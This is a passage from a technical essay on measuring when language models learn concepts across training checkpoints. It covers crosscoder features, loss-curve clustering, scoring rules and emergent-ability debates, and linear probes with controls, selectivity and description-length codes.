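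To see when a feature mattered, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would weaken if the feature were set to zero. They then divided the feature's effect at each checkpoint by the sum of its effects at all of them to get its relative indirect effect (RelIE). A feature for plural nouns that denote people, such as "students", scored 0.02 at 1 billion tokens, 0.68 at 4 billion and 0.30 at 286 billion, so it affected agreement most at the 4-billion-token checkpoint.

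Bayazit and colleagues then removed important features one by one and measured the effects. In Pythia, the relative sizes of these effects at two checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with RelIE and 0.79 with the relative decoder norm. For one kind of agreement, compared at 128 million and 1 billion tokens, the correlation was 0.93 for RelIE and only 0.32 for the norm. The test may favour RelIE somewhat, because it used only the ten features with the largest estimated effects on each task. Still, a feature's norm is a better guide to whether the hidden states contain the feature than to whether the model relies on it for a particular task.

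### Grouping examples by how their loss changes

Another way to find concepts without a list starts with the loss on individual examples. It draws on the quantization hypothesis described earlier, in which Michaud and colleagues (2023) suggested that a network learns separate skills, which they called quanta, starting with those needed most often.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) build on this hypothesis in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They show that if the $k$-th most needed skill is relevant to a fraction of examples proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, a network that has learned the first $K$ skills still has avoidable loss proportional to $K^{-\alpha}$.

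The same assumption gives a rough estimate of a library's loss share. Suppose that each skill reduces the loss by the same amount whenever an example needs it, that there are infinitely many skills, and that the library lists the 100 most needed. With $\alpha = 0.5$, those 100 skills account for about 92% of the possible improvement. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they account for only about 40%, because more of the improvement comes from rare skills.

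If skills arrive suddenly, examples that need the same skill should improve at the same time. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to identify the skills of a 9-million-parameter model learning to add three-digit numbers by grouping the digits of the answers by their loss curves. The groups largely matched digit position, such as tens or hundreds, but did not separate carrying. Even in the group with the highest proportion of carries, only 51% of the digits involved one.

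Predicting one digit can depend on several skills, so its loss curve mixes their effects. To separate them, Kangaslahti and colleagues split each example's change in loss according to how the weights moved. They chose directions in weight space in which the loss had high curvature. If a training step moves the weights by 0.1 along one direction, and the loss on an example has a slope of -3 in that direction, the method attributes a fall of about 0.3 to that direction (they also applied a correction for curvature). Adding up these changes over training gives each example a separate curve for every direction. They then grouped the curves one direction at a time, so the same digit could belong to several groups.

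This method, called POLCA, produced a group in which 97% of the digits involved a carry. An older method that splits the loss by individual weights reached 79%, so the choice of direction seems to matter. Some of the gain may also come from having more chances to find such a group, because POLCA makes groups along dozens of directions and the 97% is for the best one.

Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. They kept 26 directions, 22 of which had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. In one group, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. A group like this already consists of examples in context, so a builder could turn it into library items more easily than a crosscoder feature. But the automatic labels used only the parts of speech of the target token and the three tokens before it,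 so a group of examples that shared a topic, for instance, would have had no simple label.

The method also needs very frequent measurements. Kangaslahti and colleagues recorded the loss every 20 steps, whereas most of Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Grouping by timing also works poorly when many concepts develop together, which could be common, since Ge and colleagues saw most new features start to form around step 1,000. They also found that some features form gradually, which doesn't fit well with the idea that every skill appears suddenly.

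Minniti and colleagues tested the idea on 64 artificial tasks where they knew the skills in advance. Each task asked whether certain bits in a string included an odd number of ones, and some tasks came up more often than others. The loss on each task fell sharply, but the fall in the weighted average was 22.6 times as wide as that of a typical task. So, at least in this setting, sudden learning on individual tasks produced a smooth average.

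In another of their experiments, the network learned a simple function before a composite containing it when the composite was only slightly more common in training. When the composite was five times as common, the network usually learned it first, apparently by a direct route. A list that divides tasks into simple and composite ones may therefore suit a model trained on one body of text but not a model trained on another. Minniti and colleagues also recovered candidate quanta from the checkpoints of a transformer that turned numerals into English number names, though this model is much narrower than a general language model.

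### Checking a hand-made list against what turns up

A builder could audit a library by running its items through a crosscoder and noting which features become active. A feature that grows during training, affects the model's predictions and is inactive on every item may point to a missing concept. The audit can't establish that the list of concepts is complete.

Someone still has to name each feature. Bayazit and colleagues named features by reading the passages that activated them most strongly, without seeing their RelIE scores, and acknowledge that the names are partly subjective. One feature was active on "man", usually as a singular noun but sometimes as part of a word, as in "manned aircraft". Items about singular nouns for men would therefore test something slightly different from what the crosscoder found. Features from early checkpoints are generally harder to name, although those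 checkpoints matter most for dating the first things a model learns.

The width of the dictionary also affects the results. In their largest dictionary, Ge and colleagues found three features that were active on long passages of repeated text, each present during a different part of training. Anyone who plotted just one of them would conclude that the model had learned the concept and then lost it. Wider dictionaries split this concept into more features, even though almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 used only one of them. Ge and colleagues describe such splitting as rare and mostly confined to features that are active very often. Still, researchers choose the total number of features, so a library's builder can't measure coverage by the fraction of features that the library matches.

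The choice of checkpoints limits what an audit can find. Ge and colleagues repeated their analysis with 16 checkpoints instead of 32 and saw nearly the same overall pattern in less detail. This supports the overall pattern but is weaker evidence about any single feature. With two or three checkpoints, an audit may miss a feature that grows and fades between them.

Bayazit and colleagues also ranked features by their effect on agreement tests, so their method can add detail to the agreement part of a library but can't find a missing domain. The test sentences can also affect which features rank highly. In BLOOM, the researchers found a feature for "boss" in several languages, and think it ranked highly because that noun was prominent in their test data.

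Crosscoders also miss part of what is in the hidden states. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's hidden states with a three-checkpoint crosscoder's reconstructions, the loss rose by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The last figure is 270 times the 0.002 nats that a concept affecting 0.1% of tokens contributed in the earlier example. The crosscoder could therefore miss many rare concepts, and the loss increase is largest at the end of training, when the model has presumably learned the most of them.

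Some features may match no human concept at all. Bayazit and colleagues compare this possibility to the way the Go program AlphaGo Zero found strategies outside traditional Go knowledge. In their results, the features that mattered at 1 billion and 286 billion training tokens but not at 4 billion were often active on punctuation, line breaks or apparently random tokens. A builder can record that such features exist and how much they affect the model's predictions, but can't write questions for a concept nobody can describe.

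## Scoring a checkpoint by its answers

After the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", a checkpoint's output layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researcher has to turn those thousands of scores into one number for the item. Depending on the method used, the learning curve for the same model can rise steadily or stay flat and then jump.

### The common scores

Let $s_v$ be the output layer's score for token $v$. The model turns the scores into probabilities with

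$$p_v = \frac{e^{s_v}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Below, $c$ is the correct answer and $w$ is the wrong answer that the builder chose. The chance levels for the last two rows assume a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, like Amber's.

| Score | Formula | Chance level | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the model's written answer equals the expected text, otherwise 0 | Near 0 for open answers | Near misses, and how probable the right answer was |
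| Forced choice | 1 if $s_c > s_w$, otherwise 0 | 50% with two options, 25% with four | The size of the preference, and every other word |
| Margin | $m = s_c - s_w$ | 0 on average, if the labels are balanced | Every other word |
| Probability between the two answers | $1/(1+e^{-m})$ | 0.5 | Every other word |
| Probability in the whole vocabulary | $p_c$ | About 0.00003 | Which wrong words got the rest |
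| Average loss over $n$ tokens | $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln p_{c,i}$ | About 10.4 nats | Which wrong words got the rest |

The probability of a multi-token answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it.

Exact match is the strictest of these scores. A checkpoint that continued the cabinet prompt with "were" would get zero, although "were" agrees with "keys". The loss has a milder version of this fault, because any probability on "were" or "opened" leaves less for "are". The loss on "are" can therefore fall because the model has learned that a present-tense verb is likely here, even if it has learned nothing about number.

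Forced choice and margin avoid this by comparing only "are" with "is". But a checkpoint can then pass even when it is very unlikely to write the right word. If it gives "are" a probability of 0.0002 and "is" 0.0001, it passes with a margin of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

Researchers can also compute the loss on ordinary text and average it only over the tokens where a concept matters. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a similar score, which they call masked perplexity. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, and they computed it only on tokens that are difficult to learn, in two collections of chat conversations. They chose the tokens by difficulty, but a builder could choose them by concept instead.

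For experiments with small models, the same team scored answers in bits per byte, which is $-\log_2$ of the answer's probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes. A five-byte answer with a probability of 1/32 scores 1 bit per byte. This score gives a usable signal long before a model can write the answer. It uses only the right answer, so it can't show whether the model gives that answer a higher probability than a plausible wrong one.

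### One item at two checkpoints

The numbers in this example are invented. The item is "The keys to the cabinet", and the correct answer is "are".

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "are" | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| Score for "is" | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Forced choice | wrong | right |
| Margin | -0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of "are" between the two | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Loss on that choice | 0.97 nats | 0.47 nats |

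The forced choice goes from wrong to right, the largest change it can make, while the probability of the correct answer rises only from 0.38 to 0.62. A third checkpoint with a margin of 5 would give the correct answer a much higher probability, but its forced-choice score would be the same as the second's.

Averaging over many items smooths the curve only if the items differ. Suppose the margins on a set of items are normally distributed and their average rises from -0.5 to 0.5. If the standard deviation is 1, forced-choice accuracy rises from 31% to 69%. If it is 0.1, accuracy rises from almost 0% to almost 100%. Items from a single template probably have more similar margins than sentences from real text, which alone can make their curve steeper.

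The probability also makes a steady change in the margin look uneven. If the margin grows steadily from -4 to 4, the probability between the two answers rises from 0.02 to 0.98, but nearly half of that rise happens while the margin goes from -1 to 1.

### Jumps that come from the score

Researchers call an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, especially if it seems to appear suddenly and at a size nobody predicted. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the choice of score. Forced choice can produce such a jump, as in the invented example, and so can requiring an exact match on long answers.

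Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L, \qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p).$$

For an answer with five tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

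The number of wrong tokens falls by one at each step, but exact match rises by 14 percentage points and then by 42. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but the predicted curves look much like the published ones.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size, but scoring the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens to add, delete or replace) showed smooth improvement. With more test items, even the smaller models scored above chance. Small tasks in a library can therefore miss early progress. A checkpoint with a true accuracy of 3% would get nothing right on a 20-item task about half the time, so its curve would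 look flat while the model was improving.

In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the jumps that an earlier researcher had marked by hand appeared under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. This would be less striking if most tasks used those two scores anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps deliberately. They took image models whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size and counted only the images with an error below a cutoff. The resulting score rose suddenly, as if the larger models had gained a new ability.

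The paper compares models of different sizes, but its argument applies equally to checkpoints of one model. It could apply to the 91 tasks from Liu and colleagues, which all use exact match. Tokenizers often split "RUNNING" into more tokens than "running". If "running" is one token, "RUNNING" is three, and the model gets each token right 90% of the time, exact match gives 90% for "running" and 73% for "RUNNING". Only "running" would pass the 80% threshold that Liu and colleagues use in some of their comparisons. Longer answers could therefore explain some of the delay between simple tasks and composites.

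### Jumps that survive a change of score

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported cases of models suddenly gaining abilities were artefacts. Several later papers argue that other cases are real.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the way Schaeffer and colleagues looked for jumps in BIG-Bench. Their emergence score divides the total change in performance by a typical step between neighbouring model sizes (the square root of the median squared step). Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of $85/10 = 8.5$, which is below the cutoff even though the last step is 70 percentage points. The criticism seems fair, although the hand-marked jumps don't depend on this formula.

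Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give the most relevant reply for checkpoints in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and tested checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart. On eight of 12 benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the training loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

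Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores. The probability of the correct option showed the same turning point as accuracy. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_j (y_j - p_j)^2,$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and lower is better. This score did fall before the turning point, which might look like gradual learning. But a model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores

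$$0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75,$$

and the checkpoints before the turning point did no better than that. A model that puts all its confidence in an option chosen at random averages 1.5, so it could halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to show that jumps disappeared in LaMDA, a family of Google models. A smooth curve of that kind is good evidence of gradual learning only where it falls below the level of a uniform guess.

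*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used a different continuous score on small models trained to add numbers. It replaced exact match with the highest loss on any token in the answer, since one wrong token is enough to fail an exact match. Models that differed only in their seed still fell into separate clusters, so the cutoff in exact match can't be the only cause of the clustering. This result is evidence about how training runs differ and doesn't establish the shape of any one learning curve.

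*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use, change abruptly at the same point in training. These measures don't require marking answers right or wrong, but the changes don't show that the model learned any particular concept at that point.

So the choice of score can create a jump, and in GPT-3's arithmetic it very probably did, but some jumps remain when the score is continuous. Researchers can store the raw scores for each item and plot both forced choice and margin with little extra effort. If only the forced-choice curve jumps, the model may well have been improving steadily. Continuous scores are also preferable because they tend to be more reliable than accuracy when scores vary from checkpoint to checkpoint (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025, *Signal and Noise*).

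### When the checkpoint fails the format

Du and colleagues' result has another possible explanation. MMLU questions usually come with lettered options, and a checkpoint can fail them because it hasn't learned what to do with the letters. (It can also fail because its output layer hasn't caught up with its hidden states.)

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of the same questions. One question asks what the Earth's core is mostly made of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In the lettered version, the prompt lists the options as A to D and the model has to answer "B". In the completion version, the prompt contains only the question and the word "Answer:". The researcher adds each option to the end in turn and counts the one the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The completion version is closer to the model's training, because it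 only measures how likely the model considers a piece of text.

They followed an earlier Ai2 model, OLMo-7B-0424, through training. It scored at chance on the lettered version of MMLU until about 400 billion tokens, although the completion version already showed that it knew some of the answers. Later, the completion score levelled off and the lettered score overtook it. Anyone who used only lettered questions would have concluded that the model learned all 57 MMLU subjects at around 400 billion tokens, although what it mainly learned then was to answer with a letter.

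Finished models show the same split. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the eight weakest of 15 models were near chance with letters but above chance with completions. The strongest model, Llama 3 70B, scored higher with letters (93.7%) than with completions (69.0%). In the completion version, the model never sees the other options, so it can't compare them, and options such as "none of the above" don't work.

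This probably explains part of the MMLU jump that Du and colleagues found, since their continuous scores still depended on the multiple-choice format. They have some evidence that it isn't the whole explanation. RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, and they attribute the difference to how hard the tests are. GSM8K, which has no answer options, began to improve at the same loss as MMLU, but they scored it by exact match, which can produce such a curve on its own.

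Completion scores need one more decision, because longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.1 beats a three-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.4, since $0.4^3 = 0.064$. If the researcher divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, the longer answer wins. Gu and colleagues compare this with dividing by the number of characters and with subtracting the answer's log-probability when the question is missing:

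$$\ln P(\text{answer after question}) - \ln P(\text{answer after "Answer:" alone}).$$

The subtraction helps with unusual wording, such as "whirlpool bath" where most people would write "bathtub". The scoring rule recommended for each benchmark did almost as well as the best rule for each model. A library should still use the same rule for all checkpoints.

Gu and colleagues recommend running both versions and reporting the better score. Ai2 did this for its next series, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes. The rule makes sense for comparing finished models but is poor for a learning curve, because the curve would follow completions early in training and letters later, with a bend where the two cross. It is better to plot the two scores separately. For Pythia, completions are the obvious choice, since even at the end of training the larger of the two Pythia models compared gained nothing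 from letters on any of the ten benchmarks.

Examples in the prompt cause a similar problem. A checkpoint shown "walk, walking" and then "run" has to work out the task from the examples before it can answer "running". A much earlier checkpoint might have completed "She was" with "running". *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of learning from the prompt, memory and knowledge of language.

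Copying a word, one of Liu and colleagues' simplest tasks, can serve as a rough check of whether a checkpoint can follow the examples in a prompt. If it fails to copy in this format, its failures on other tasks are weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge they test. Passing doesn't establish that it can follow the examples in harder tasks, because copying is probably the easiest pattern to pick up. The cabinet items avoid this problem because each prompt is an unfinished sentence with no examples to follow.

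### Why yes-or-no questions swing

BoolQ is a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. Ettinger and colleagues removed it and other benchmarks with two answer choices from the suite they used to develop Olmo 3, because they found that models usually oscillated between predicting the more common answer and the less common one. Their noise analysis used the last 50 checkpoints of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, so scores can evidently remain unsteady even after long training.

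The early bias towards plural verbs in Evanson and colleagues' models was a lean of the same kind. To see how a lean moves the score, let $k$ be how strongly the question pushes the model towards the correct answer, and let $b$ be a general lean towards "yes". The margins are then

$$m_{\text{yes}} = k + b \quad \text{and} \quad m_{\text{no}} = k - b,$$

where the first applies to items whose answer is "yes" and the second to items whose answer is "no". Suppose that $k = 0.2$ and that 60% of the answers are "yes". If $b$ drifts from 0.5 to -0.5, the model switches from always "yes" to always "no", and accuracy falls from 60% to 40% although $k$ hasn't changed.

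Balanced labels remove this swing, as they do for the cabinet items. But forced-choice accuracy on a balanced set stays at 50% until $k$ is larger than the lean. With a lean of $b = 0.6$, a rise in $k$ from 0.4 to 0.7 takes accuracy from 50% to 100%. This jump also comes from the scoring method. The average margin on a balanced set equals $k$ whatever the lean, so it would rise from 0.4 to 0.7. Separate scores for the "yes" and "no" items would show the lean directly.

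The builder can also ask each question in ways that require opposite answers, such as "Is the subject plural?" and "Is the subject singular?". A bias towards "yes" raises the margin on one and lowers it on the other, so it cancels out in the average if it is about equally strong for both. Repeating the questions with other answer words, such as "true" and "false", shows whether the result depends on using "yes" and "no". The answers to the examples in the prompt also need to be balanced. Gu and colleagues chose their examples by hand to avoid sets such as four As and one B, which could push a model towards "A".

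The scoring method can also add bias towards one answer. Dividing the log-probability by the number of characters favours "yes" because it is one letter longer than "no", and Gu and colleagues found that this accidentally raised some models' BoolQ scores. They considered subtracting each answer's log-probability without the question, which would remove some of the bias, but argued that a model should be able to produce such common words without a correction. That is reasonable for a finished model, but the correction seems more useful for early checkpoints, where the bias may be changing faster than the knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues dropped BoolQ instead of rewriting it, so their work doesn't show how much balanced labels or several phrasings would have steadied the curve.

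## Scoring a checkpoint by its hidden states

A linear probe can test a checkpoint for a concept without the model answering any questions, so the result doesn't depend on the answer format, a bias towards "yes" or how far the output layer has developed. But the researcher has to train the probe on labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned from the labels rather than what the model learned from its training text.

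### Training a probe at every checkpoint

For the cabinet items, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run all 320 prompts through one checkpoint without changing its weights.
2. At every layer, store the hidden state $h$ of the last token, such as "cabinet". By this point the model has read the subject and has to predict the verb.
3. Train a linear probe on four of the five folds. The probe computes
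$$P(\text{plural}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$
and training adjusts only the list of weights $w$ and the number $b$.
4. Test the probe on the remaining fold, and repeat until every fold has been the test fold once.
5. Do the same for every layer and every checkpoint, and plot the test accuracy.

Only accuracy on held-out items counts, because the probe can almost always fit its training items perfectly, even when their labels are random. Each hidden state in the billion-parameter Pythia has 2,048 numbers, so the probe has 2,048 weights to fit to 256 training items.

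Each probe takes little compute to train, but a study needs many of them. Wang and colleagues trained 21,888 probes on this model, counting the matching controls, to cover 12 concepts at 16 layers and 19 checkpoints with three seeds. The hidden states for the cabinet items take up only about 21 MB per checkpoint at two bytes per number.

The researcher also has to decide which layer's score to plot. Choosing the layer with the highest test score at each checkpoint inflates the curve, because some layers score well by luck. It is safer to plot every layer, or to choose the layer using items outside the test set.

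### What a probe can learn by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019) explain in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* why a high score can mislead. Because a hidden state usually still identifies the word it came from, a flexible probe given enough examples could memorise which words are nouns and which are verbs, even if the model had never grouped them that way. In principle, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from a hidden state that preserves everything in the input.

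Researchers use several controls to check for this:

| Control | What the researcher changes | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | Each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs | The probe can memorise labels word by word |
| Untrained model | The hidden states come from the random starting weights | The task needs little or no language learning |
| Prompt's words alone | The probe gets the words but no hidden states | The wording gives the label away |
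| Shuffled labels | The labels move at random between items | Related items appear in both training and test sets, or the code has a fault |

An untrained model can preserve a surprising amount of information, because its random weights still turn each word into its own fixed vector. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) probed untrained copies of BERT, a model that fills in blanks. The probes scored above 60% F1 on parts of speech and on coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). F1 falls if a probe misses true cases or claims false ones. A learning curve for parts of speech should therefore start from the untrained model's score, not from zero. That score is easy to measure for Pythia, because its public checkpoints include step 0.

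The words-only control can take two forms. He and colleagues gave a probe the tokens of the cabinet prompts, and it stayed near chance. This is expected, because they had kept each noun in a single fold, so the probe was tested on new nouns and memorising plurals couldn't help. A stricter form gives the probe the model's vectors for single words, before any layer has processed them in context. "Keys" and "books" may already have similar vectors, so the probe could recognise a new plural. Abdelwahab and colleagues' 87% for ambition came from a control of the stricter form.

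In Wang and colleagues' agreement data, a baseline using only the last word before the verb reached 84.7% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for always choosing the more common label. Each sentence had at least one noun between the subject and the verb, and those nouns always had the opposite number to the subject, so the baseline could probably predict a singular verb from a plural noun. The probe on the 410-million-parameter Pythia reached about 93% after roughly 1,000 steps, which is only about 8 percentage points above the last-word baseline but 26 points above always choosing the more common label.

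Probes should score close to chance on shuffled labels. With 320 balanced items, luck alone could easily produce 55% accuracy. The probes used by He and colleagues stayed below 56% on shuffled labels, which suggests that their folds weren't leaking answers.

### Selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's control task gives a number to subtract from the probe's score. They drew a random part of speech for each distinct word, using the same overall frequencies as the real labels. If "run" drew "adjective", it was an adjective in every sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe on these labels and defined

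$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 part-of-speech labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored almost the same on the real labels (97.3%) but 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real labels. The higher selectivity of linear probes is the main argument for using them, although they can also memorise a lot, given their score on the random labels.

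Selectivity can reverse a ranking. Suppose that a probe scores 0.92 at an early checkpoint, with 0.71 on its control task, and that a probe at a later checkpoint scores 0.85, with 0.45 on its control. (These numbers are invented.) The selectivities are

$$0.92 - 0.71 = 0.21 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.85 - 0.45 = 0.40.$$

The concept has become harder to decode as measured by accuracy, but much easier as measured by selectivity. Hewitt and Liang found a smaller reversal between two layers of ELMo. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), while the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would also help a probe on the real task.

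In the invented example, selectivity rose only because the control score fell by 0.26 while the real score fell by 0.07. The later checkpoint may just make individual words harder to identify. Because selectivity can rise without any improvement in the concept itself, researchers should plot the real and control scores alongside it.

The control task is also of little use for the cabinet items. A probe can succeed on random labels only for words in its training set, and the folds hold out whole nouns, so the test nouns never appear in training. Unless the probe can predict the labels from other words in the prompt, control accuracy will stay near 50%, and selectivity will be about accuracy minus 50 points. The control is more useful for labelled corpora, where most words in the test set also occur in the training set.

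Two papers question how Hewitt and Liang interpret the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random label makes the task unnaturally simple. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so memorising alone is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that gets its labels by prompting the model. It scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, though another test in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper suggests that the hidden states themselves carry information that helps with random labels, so a high control score doesn't have to come from the probe.

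Both objections seem right, but they mostly limit what selectivity means. Selectivity still shows how far a probe could get by memorising words. If the likely shortcut is something else, the control should match that shortcut. Wang and colleagues tied the random labels in their agreement control to the last word before the verb, which suits that task well.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly controls for position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers insert it into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives every position its own random label. A stricter one shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves position exactly as informative as before.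 All 50 main probes beat the stricter control.

### Counting bits instead of errors

Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard it is for a probe to extract the labels from the hidden states. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels. In their setup, two people have the hidden states but only one has the labels, and she wants to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the usual loss in bits instead of nats. Without a probe, sending one of $K$ equally likely labels takes $\log_2 K$ bits.

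The receiver can't use a probe that he doesn't have. In the version called the online code, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without a probe. Both people train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the receiver has all the labels. The total is the description length:

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels } t_i + 1 \text{ to } t_{i+1}),$$

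where the blocks end at items $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$ and $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ items.

Here is an invented example with 320 items and two labels:

| Labels sent | Bits per label, checkpoint A | Bits per label, checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 21 to 40 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 41 to 80 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 81 to 160 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 161 to 320 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total bits | 74 | 140 |

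After 160 examples the probes do equally well, so their final accuracies would probably be similar. But the probe for checkpoint A found the pattern with far fewer examples, and its code is about half as long. Voita and Titov's other version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights as well as the labels, so a complicated probe makes the code longer.

They tried both codes on ELMo's context-independent word vectors. A probe scored higher on Hewitt and Liang's random labels (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%), so selectivity would have been negative. But the variational code took 267,000 bits for the random labels and 163,000 for the real ones. They repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, while the real labels always had the shorter code.

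Description length also separates trained models from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. For parts of speech, accuracy in the first layer was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, although the random version kept ELMo's trained word vectors. The online code was 192,000 bits long for the trained model and 294,000 for the random one.

*An Analysis on How Pre-Trained Language Models Learn Different Aspects* (Gjinika, Arici and colleagues) computes the online code at every checkpoint of three small Pythia models, and at every layer of the two larger ones. The largest has 24 layers and 154 checkpoints, so each task takes 3,696 runs for that model, and each run trains ten small networks on growing portions of the data.

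One of their tasks was to separate jokes from serious sentences, many of them newspaper headlines. The two sets differ in style and subject as well as humour, so a probe that recognised headlines would get a short code without detecting any humour. Description length measures how easily a probe can find some pattern that predicts the labels, so the library's builder still has to make sure that the pattern is the concept.

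### Refitting the probe or freezing it

To score many checkpoints, a researcher can either train a new probe for each one or freeze one probe and use it on all of them. The hidden states of two checkpoints don't share a fixed set of coordinates, so freezing the probe doesn't necessarily make the comparison fairer in the way that keeping the questions the same does.

Suppose that every hidden state $h$ rotates to $Rh$ between two checkpoints, where $R$ is a rotation. All the distances between hidden states stay the same, so nothing has become harder to decode. A new probe can rotate its weights to match:

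$$(Rw) \cdot (Rh) = w \cdot h.$$

The frozen probe still computes $w \cdot (Rh)$, which can be quite different. To see how much this matters, let plural subjects average $+1$ along the probe's direction and singular ones $-1$, with random scatter of 0.5 in every direction. If the line between the two averages then turns away from the frozen probe, the accuracies are:

| Angle turned | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
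|---|---|---|
| 0° | 98% | 98% |
| 45° | 92% | 98% |
| 80° | 64% | 98% |
| 90° | 50% | 98% |
| 180° | 2% | 98% |

A curve from frozen probes could show a concept disappearing when its representation has only moved. A refitted probe measures what is decodable at that checkpoint, which is usually the right measure for a question library. But each new probe can rely on a different pattern. An early probe might use the identity of words and a later one the concept, and a smooth accuracy curve wouldn't show the change. This is one reason to refit the controls at every checkpoint too.

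Frozen probes are still useful for testing whether two checkpoints represent a concept in the same way. If the frozen probe fails and a refitted one succeeds, the researcher can look for a rotation that maps one checkpoint's hidden states onto the other's. He and colleagues used this method, orthogonal Procrustes alignment, to compare output layers from different checkpoints. For hidden states, it would be best to fit the rotation on text outside the library so that it can't adapt to the test items.

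Some early work seemed to provide evidence against refitted probes. Saphra and Lopez (*Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, 2018) refitted nonlinear classifiers after each of 50 passes through a Wikipedia corpus. The classifiers' results stayed nearly flat, even though the model's hidden states and predictions changed a lot. They concluded that such classifiers were ineffective for studying how a model learns.

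Saphra and Lopez may have taken their first measurement too late. One pass through their corpus was about 227 million tokens, and in *Subspace Chronicles*, probe scores for parts of speech had mostly levelled off after 133 million. The models differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the flat curves. Their classifiers may also have been memorising common words, as Saphra and Lopez suspected.

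### Measuring how far a representation moves

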